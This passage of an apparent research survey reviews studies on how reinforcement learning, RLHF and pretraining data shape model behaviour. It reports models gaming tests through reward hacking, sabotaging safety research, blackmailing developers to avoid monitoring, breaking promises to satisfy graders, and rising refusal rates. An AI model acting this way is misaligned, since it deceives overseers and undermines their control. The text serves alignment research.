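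Most experiments of this kind have used rewards from automatic tests or written criteria rather than people's comparisons. They show how reinforcement learning can shape the rule a model follows, but they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

### When training rewards cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also gets worse in other ways. They gave a language model information about possible exploits, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The reward came from automatic checks, not from human preferences. The model learned to exploit the checks, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for example by trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers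 call this spread from one bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the model with RLHF, the only stage of the experiment whose reward was meant to represent human preferences. After RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it takes a series of actions using software tools. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more diverse prompts in RLHF, and inoculation prompting.

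Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that cheating suggests a bad character only when it breaks a rule. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

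Jose and Stastny replicated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made some of the test answers wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The reward again came from the tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then measured misalignment in simulated conversations and in two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in the other it could gain influence by framing a colleague for misconduct. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompts learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

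Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the permission in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model expressed this view when asked directly and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. Some of this misalignment predated reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario. A model's stated opinion of a rule can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change its behaviour.

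The link between cheating and wider misbehaviour is stronger in some models than others. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute ran another replication in 2026, using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat, but misalignment appeared only in some models and some runs. Inoculation prompting gave no measurable benefit, and a prompt that asked the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment. Misalignment was rare on most tests and the error bars were wide, so these results are weak evidence against inoculation prompting.

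### Repairs that depend on the setting

RLHF can repair a model's behaviour in chat without repairing it in agentic tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

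Mixing good and bad examples had the same effect. When 20 per cent of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers like code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. Someone who ran only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that the good examples had cancelled out the bad ones.

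Inoculation prompting can leave a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own answers or when the training data included reasoning, both of which are closer to how developers use reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that training can teach a model different rules for different settings. Even if a model behaves well in conversation, a developer therefore has to test it on agentic tasks to find out whether preference training has made it safe as an agent.

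### Rewarding honesty and caution directly

Good behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote conversations in which these traits were hard to maintain, set in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. In one kind of scenario, the assistant has to help plan a risky firmware update in stages. The reward was based on written criteria for a good answer in each conversation rather than on human preferences.

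The trait conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on the standard data. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. On 53 other benchmarks, covering subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health advice, the trait-trained model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

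To test how widely the effect generalised, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with trait conversations only about health. It outperformed the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming problems that could not be solved honestly. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The gain on a test of general misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, was not statistically significant. In the reverse experiment, a model whose trait conversations excluded health and science still improved on health benchmarks.

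The improvement depended on the reward. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the trait reward, but none did when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This matters for RLHF because raters often judge general helpfulness. But the control did not use human comparisons, so it does not show what the model would have learned from raters' preferences on the same conversations.

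Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 per cent of requests and the standard model 13.2 per cent. In everyday chat the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 per cent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers where neither model had refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

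That average overstates how well the traits transferred, because seven of the 20 evaluations tested the trained traits themselves. The average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. One evaluation tested for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's or developer's. The score on requests the model didn't refuse barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.551, while refusals rose by 10 points. Refusing may be the right response in such a test, but it is a narrower achievement than doing the task honestly.

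The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. The smaller gain could mean that the benefit is weaker in ordinary use or that these evaluations had less room for improvement.

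### Whether the improvement lasts

Persistence is how well trained behaviour survives pressure to change it. Jagadeesh and colleagues first tested it with system prompts that told the models to play a character who gives bad medical advice. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when a prompt encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not stopped responding to system prompts.

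They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

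The trait-trained model learned much of the bad medical advice, but its behaviour in other areas worsened much less. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, where narrow training causes broad harm.

But the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. A large amount of reinforcement learning may make many behaviours harder to change, whatever it rewards. To test this, they would have to give the same harmful training to the model that had received standard reinforcement learning.

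Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also makes bad behaviour more persistent. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments in four artificial environments with loopholes in their rewards. In several cases, a model's exploits lasted longer when it had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them through supervised fine-tuning. If this holds generally, persistence is valuable only when training has taught the right behaviour. Good behaviour that seems persistent may also not survive further training.

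### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Good benchmark scores and persistent good behaviour don't show which rule a model follows. A model may be honest in every test because it has learned that graders reward honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research tried to measure reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

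Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult software tests is hacking the reward, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well if it predicts that its grader will reward good behaviour.

One test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. This sometimes works. A checkpoint saved partway through the training of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, alongside stray metadata showing that a grader rewarded even ones. It decided to satisfy the grader. But capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a trap, and chose the style the user preferred.

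Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, trains two copies of the same model. One copy trains on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. The other trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which don't mention the preferences.

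The researchers use two opposing preferences because a single one would be ambiguous. A model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. If the documents also say that users prefer single quotation marks, a wish to please users no longer explains why the model uses double ones.

If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, then

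Grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer opposes it − rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader opposes it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the developer. To compare results across tasks, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, rises from 50 to 73 per cent and from 95 to 98 per cent are both about 1 unit.

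The gap measures how much more the grader's preference influences the model than the developer's does. If the grader's preference moves the log-odds of a feature by g in the direction it favours, and the developer's moves them by d in the direction it favours, the gap is 2(g − d). It is zero when both preferences influence the model equally, whether strongly or not at all. It can also be zero if the model fails to recall the documents during the task, so a small gap does not prove that a model isn't reward-seeking.

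### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They attribute the effect to rewards for successful outcomes, not to human preferences. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law. They expected the law to have little influence.

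Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew during training. The gaps among those three changed much less, so a general increase in the models' obedience would not explain the pattern. The rise in the grader's advantage was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test that involved a promise, and weaker on two others.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers used the same method to test honesty. In the promise test, the model had to tell a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

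| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, gave similar results.

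After training on these documents, the late checkpoint broke promises 87 per cent of the time, close to its rate before it trained on any documents. The large effect came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. One interpretation is that the model already acted as if graders rewarded completion, and became honest when it learned that they rewarded honesty. If so, telling a reward-seeking model that its grader rewards honesty would improve its behaviour, but only while the model believed the claim.

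These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the run is only one example. Safety training might have reduced the gap, or it might have taught the model that graders also reward safe behaviour. Finding out would require applying the method to checkpoints from before and after that training.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check that the method could identify a known preference, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. This is plausible, but they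 proposed it after the check had failed.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The reward came from software tests, not human preferences. On one coding feature, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. This agrees with Redwood's independent judgement that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

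The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that by cheating they had also learned something more general about satisfying graders. OpenAI had already released the model with the starting gap of 33 points, so reward-seeking is not confined to unfinished checkpoints or models deliberately trained to cheat.

The method relies on the documents changing only a model's beliefs about the parties. Jose and Stastny's results give reason for caution. Their documents made a model describe cheating favourably, but also increased the wider misbehaviour they were meant to prevent. Documents that taught the model a new link between cheating and a style of moral reasoning did steer its later behaviour as intended. Invented preferences about quotation marks are also new to a model, so the coding results may be more reliable than the honesty results, where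 the model's existing beliefs about graders could weaken the documents' effect.

Faults in the documents could bias all the gaps in one direction, but they would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints remembered the documents better, and found that none accounted for the rise. Most of the tasks were short, so it is uncertain whether the same tendency appears in long projects.

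### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Evidence from Anthropic, most of it summarised by Højmark and colleagues, points in the same direction. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the direction associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

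Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a grader gap. A student who knows an essay will be marked may still write what they think is true. In Anthropic's experiments on Fable 5, suppressing grader awareness mostly changed style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The related activations were also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for either measurement. On prompts designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, although the later one had a much larger grader gap in the document experiments. Both acted to satisfy the grader more often, in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

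### Why training can spread both good and bad behaviour

These experiments do not contradict one another, because they rewarded different things. Suppose a model starts with even odds of choosing the intended rule or the rule of satisfying the grader, and applies its choice to every task. On 95 per cent of training tasks, the two rules earn the same reward. On the other 5 per cent, the intended rule earns 1 point more, so its average advantage is 0.05. But if the reweighting formula applies to the choice of rule, with β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of the intended rule by e^(0.05/0.02), or 12.2, which gives the model a 92 per cent chance of following it.

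If a further 10 per cent of tasks have faulty tests that give 1 point more for cheating, the intended rule's average advantage becomes −0.05, and the model follows it only 8 per cent of the time. A small share of the training data can determine which rule the model usually follows if the rules earn different rewards only there.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports results of this kind from experiments with automatically checkable rewards. Models often learned to break rules when doing so increased their reward, even when only a minority of the training tasks offered the opportunity. The rule-breaking carried over to new tasks, and so did safety behaviour learned in other training.

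The example assumes that a model learns a single rule for every setting. If it can learn one rule for chat and another for agentic tasks, then each setting has its own odds, and rewarding good behaviour in chat does little to improve behaviour in agentic tasks. That would fit what MacDiarmid and colleagues found after RLHF. But the effects of training sometimes spread between settings, as GPT-5.4's goblin habit and the benefits of training on health conversations did. Nobody can yet predict reliably which behaviours will spread. The internal features linked to morally dubious characters may partly explain why some do, since changing a character would affect many settings.

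A reward-seeking model could also produce much of Jagadeesh's result. If the trait training taught it that graders value honesty and caution, it would score better on most benchmarks that test those qualities. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against scheming generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders, so whether a model has the traits or only seeks reward may matter in practice. The resistance to harmful fine-tuning is some evidence for a deeper change, but it has the weakness that Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test their models with contrastive documents, which would be a more direct test.

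### The missing test of RLHF

None of these studies measured reward-seeking before and after training on human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation, while a coding model might be more sensitive in programming tasks, which an experiment could test.

1. Start with one supervised fine-tuned model and make several copies. Train one on a reward model fitted to ordinary human comparisons, and one on a reward model fitted to comparisons by people with the time and tools to check the answers. Train another on automatically checkable rewards, and give a fourth the same amount of supervised fine-tuning. Use the same prompts where possible.
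2. Save checkpoints throughout. At each one, fine-tune pairs of copies on documents that give raters and users opposite preferences. Begin with harmless choices, such as lists or paragraphs, to establish whether the method works in conversation.
3. Repeat the test with sycophancy. In one set of documents, raters reward agreement with mistaken users while the users want corrections, and in the other set the preferences are reversed.
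4. Test every model on agentic tasks as well as in chat, and repeat the preference training with a more diverse set of prompts.

If the model's agreement followed the raters' supposed preferences more closely as preference training continued, RLHF would be teaching it to seek approval. If training on ordinary comparisons had this effect but training on carefully checked ones did not, better judgements would be part of the solution. If both had this effect, correcting the raters' mistakes would not be enough, because a model could learn to please even very good judges.

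If the gap did not grow, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents. The researchers would then need to repeat the test on a model deliberately trained to please raters, to show that the method can detect reward-seeking in conversation at all.

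## Changing the pretraining data instead

If a base model learns a bad habit from its training text, developers can change that text and leave less for RLHF to correct. They can filter out bad documents, rewrite them, or keep them and label them with a quality score. They can also add documents that show the behaviour they want. Some developers make these changes throughout pretraining and others only in midtraining, a shorter stage just before post-training.

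### Labelling text with a preference score

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using automatic scorers in place of human judgement. For toxicity, the scorer was a classifier that rated each sentence. In the most successful method, conditional training, the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence and trained the model to predict the text as usual. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker.

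If the model learns perfectly, conditioning on the "good" marker multiplies each sentence's ordinary probability by its chance of being labelled good, then rescales the results to sum to one. Conditional training is therefore a form of reweighting, like RLHF, which multiplies by e^(score/β) instead. The model still learns to write bad sentences, and prompting it with the "bad" marker could produce them.

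Errors in the labels limit how well this works. Suppose 10 per cent of sentences are toxic and the classifier misses one in five of them. Out of every 100 sentences, it would mark 90 harmless ones and 2 toxic ones as good, so even a model that learned perfectly from these labels would write toxic sentences 2.2 per cent of the time.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output furthest from GPT-3's, a distance the researchers used as a rough measure of lost capability. Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but did worse at writing code.

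Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the labels could be introduced later in training. On leaks of personal information, where lower scores are better, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013. Models given feedback only from halfway through training scored 0.0018, and those given it only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. These results favour early feedback, but they don't include a comparison with RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. They also used the same scorers for training and testing, so the results can't reveal the scorers' mistakes.

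### Rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rated web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about why such requests are harmful.

Before post-training, the ordinary model complied with 44 per cent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one with 11 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning that included refusals brought both rates close to zero, but the difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on harmless school maths problems. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after that step and the average score on nine capability tests.

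| Pretraining data | Harmful answers | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Tagging harmful passages during pretraining reduced the rate further, to about 8 per cent, while adding the tags only during fine-tuning left it at about 30 per cent. The tags also allow a search procedure that drops continuations likely to lead to a tag. Average capability was stable, but maths accuracy fell from 7.0 to 4.7 per cent. Models this small can barely do the maths anyway.

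These results are good evidence that safety training in pretraining can survive later, unrelated fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that pretraining is the best place for it, because the altered models were trained on far more refusals and moral lessons in total than the ordinary model, and the ordinary model did not go through RLHF.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the interventions began, using similar data and models of the same size. Before that point, the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 0 or 20 per cent worked best, so the right starting point depends on what happens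 to the model later.

### What a model reads about AI

Web text contains many stories and papers about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on them makes a model behave like the systems they describe. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

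Each scenario in the test offered two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
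|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Because DPO trains on preferences, this experiment comes closest to testing whether preference training makes the change to the pretraining data unnecessary. It didn't, but the comparison was uneven, because the post-training safety data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the synthetic documents dealt with the deception and power-seeking covered by the test.

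After post-training, the model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. This doesn't fit the idea that bad text simply makes bad models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target.

Adding good examples lowered average capability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training required about a tenth as much synthetic text and gave a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples appeared throughout.

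Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about 10 per cent of pretraining documents. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than one that saw the same reflections only at the end. Adding the reflections only at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

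The two studies may disagree because Tice and colleagues added documents that resembled their test much more closely. If so, adding documents late may be enough to teach a model about anticipated situations, while values that must carry over to unfamiliar situations need to be taught earlier. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the fine-tuning answers resembled the reflections. Minder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". That goes beyond their evidence, because they used only supervised fine-tuning.

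### Knowledge a model may need

A model that has never read anything harmful may fail to recognise a harmful request. The models trained only on safe pages became less safe, which supports this objection to filtering. But removing discussion of AI reduced misalignment in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, so filtering doesn't always backfire.

Filtering is most useful when the knowledge itself is dangerous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. This reduced accuracy above chance on a test of dangerous knowledge by 33 per cent, with no loss of useful capabilities. The absolute drop was small, from 33.7 to about 30.8 per cent according to an unofficial summary of the paper.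 If guessing scores 25 per cent, the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to about 5.8.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats kept a model ignorant of the subject even when people tampered with it. Safeguards added in post-training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. But filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it.

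Flattery is one such behaviour. A model needs no rare facts to flatter someone, and a model that had never seen flattery might be worse at recognising when it was doing it.

### The filter's own mistakes

A filter is usually a learned score, like a reward model, and can have similar biases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines four widely used filters, including a list of sexual vocabulary and a toxicity classifier trained on online comments. A word list can't separate a medical page from pornography if both use the same words.

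More capable filters make mistakes too. Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a safety scorer, and it rated a student's article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. They used other scorers for the final data and took the higher of two scores for each page, which caught more harmful pages but also flagged more harmless ones.

One advantage of filters over reward models is that they score text that already exists, so training doesn't search for answers that exploit their errors. A mistaken filter can remove knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer could train the missing material back in without retraining the model from scratch.

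### Behaviour that appears later

Changing the pretraining data can't remove the source of a bad behavior if that source isn't in the data. Models have learned to cheat on programming tests because cheating earned a reward, and several base models rarely gave in to users' wrong suggestions until their developers tuned them. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on no unsafe pictures still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones.

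Earlier training might still affect what a model learns from a bad reward, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and Jose and Stastny found that documents excusing cheating did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that followed the cheating.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

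The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A few errors in post-training can therefore outweigh a much larger body of earlier text.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task.

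Results from AI labs are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, but Anthropic researchers found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on agentic tests and that the effects could survive reinforcement learning.

It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. In the experiments on behaviour, the models that researchers pretrained from scratch had at most 6.9 billion parameters and saw at most about 600 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues trained the largest of them, which were still orders of magnitude smaller than the biggest models in use. Minder and colleagues found that starting early improved scores on the moral dilemmas by about 4 points in their smaller model and 19 in their larger one. That is encouraging, but two sizes can't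 establish a trend, and the larger model also trained on five times as much text.

### A fair comparison with RLHF

The results support combining data changes with post-training, but not replacing RLHF, because the experiments mostly measured unsafe or misaligned choices rather than whether people found the answers more useful. Developers already combine the two. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data, then training a separate safety model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and distilling its behaviour into the final model.

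Nobody yet knows whether money is better spent early or late in training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Synthetic documents made up 1 per cent of the text, so training on them took roughly 200 of those hours, but the researchers also had to generate them with other models. A fair test would count everything each method needs, including scoring pages, writing documents, paying raters and training. It could compare four versions of a model, each made with the same total budget.

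| Version | Pretraining data | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF only | Ordinary | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with the whole safety budget |
| Data only | Altered | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Both | Altered | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with the budget split |
| Same documents, later | Ordinary | Fine-tuning on the documents added to the altered data, then RLHF |

Researchers would need to train each version several times, at two or more sizes. They should test helpfulness, sycophancy, agentic behaviour and capability, then repeat the tests after harmless fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with a faulty grader. They should also judge the answers with something other than the scorer that selected the data.

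If the data-only version matched the others on every test, developers could do without RLHF. If the combined version beat the one that saw the same documents later, training on them early would have its own benefit. If the combined and later-document versions did equally well, the documents' content would matter more than their timing, and developers could improve existing models without pretraining them again.
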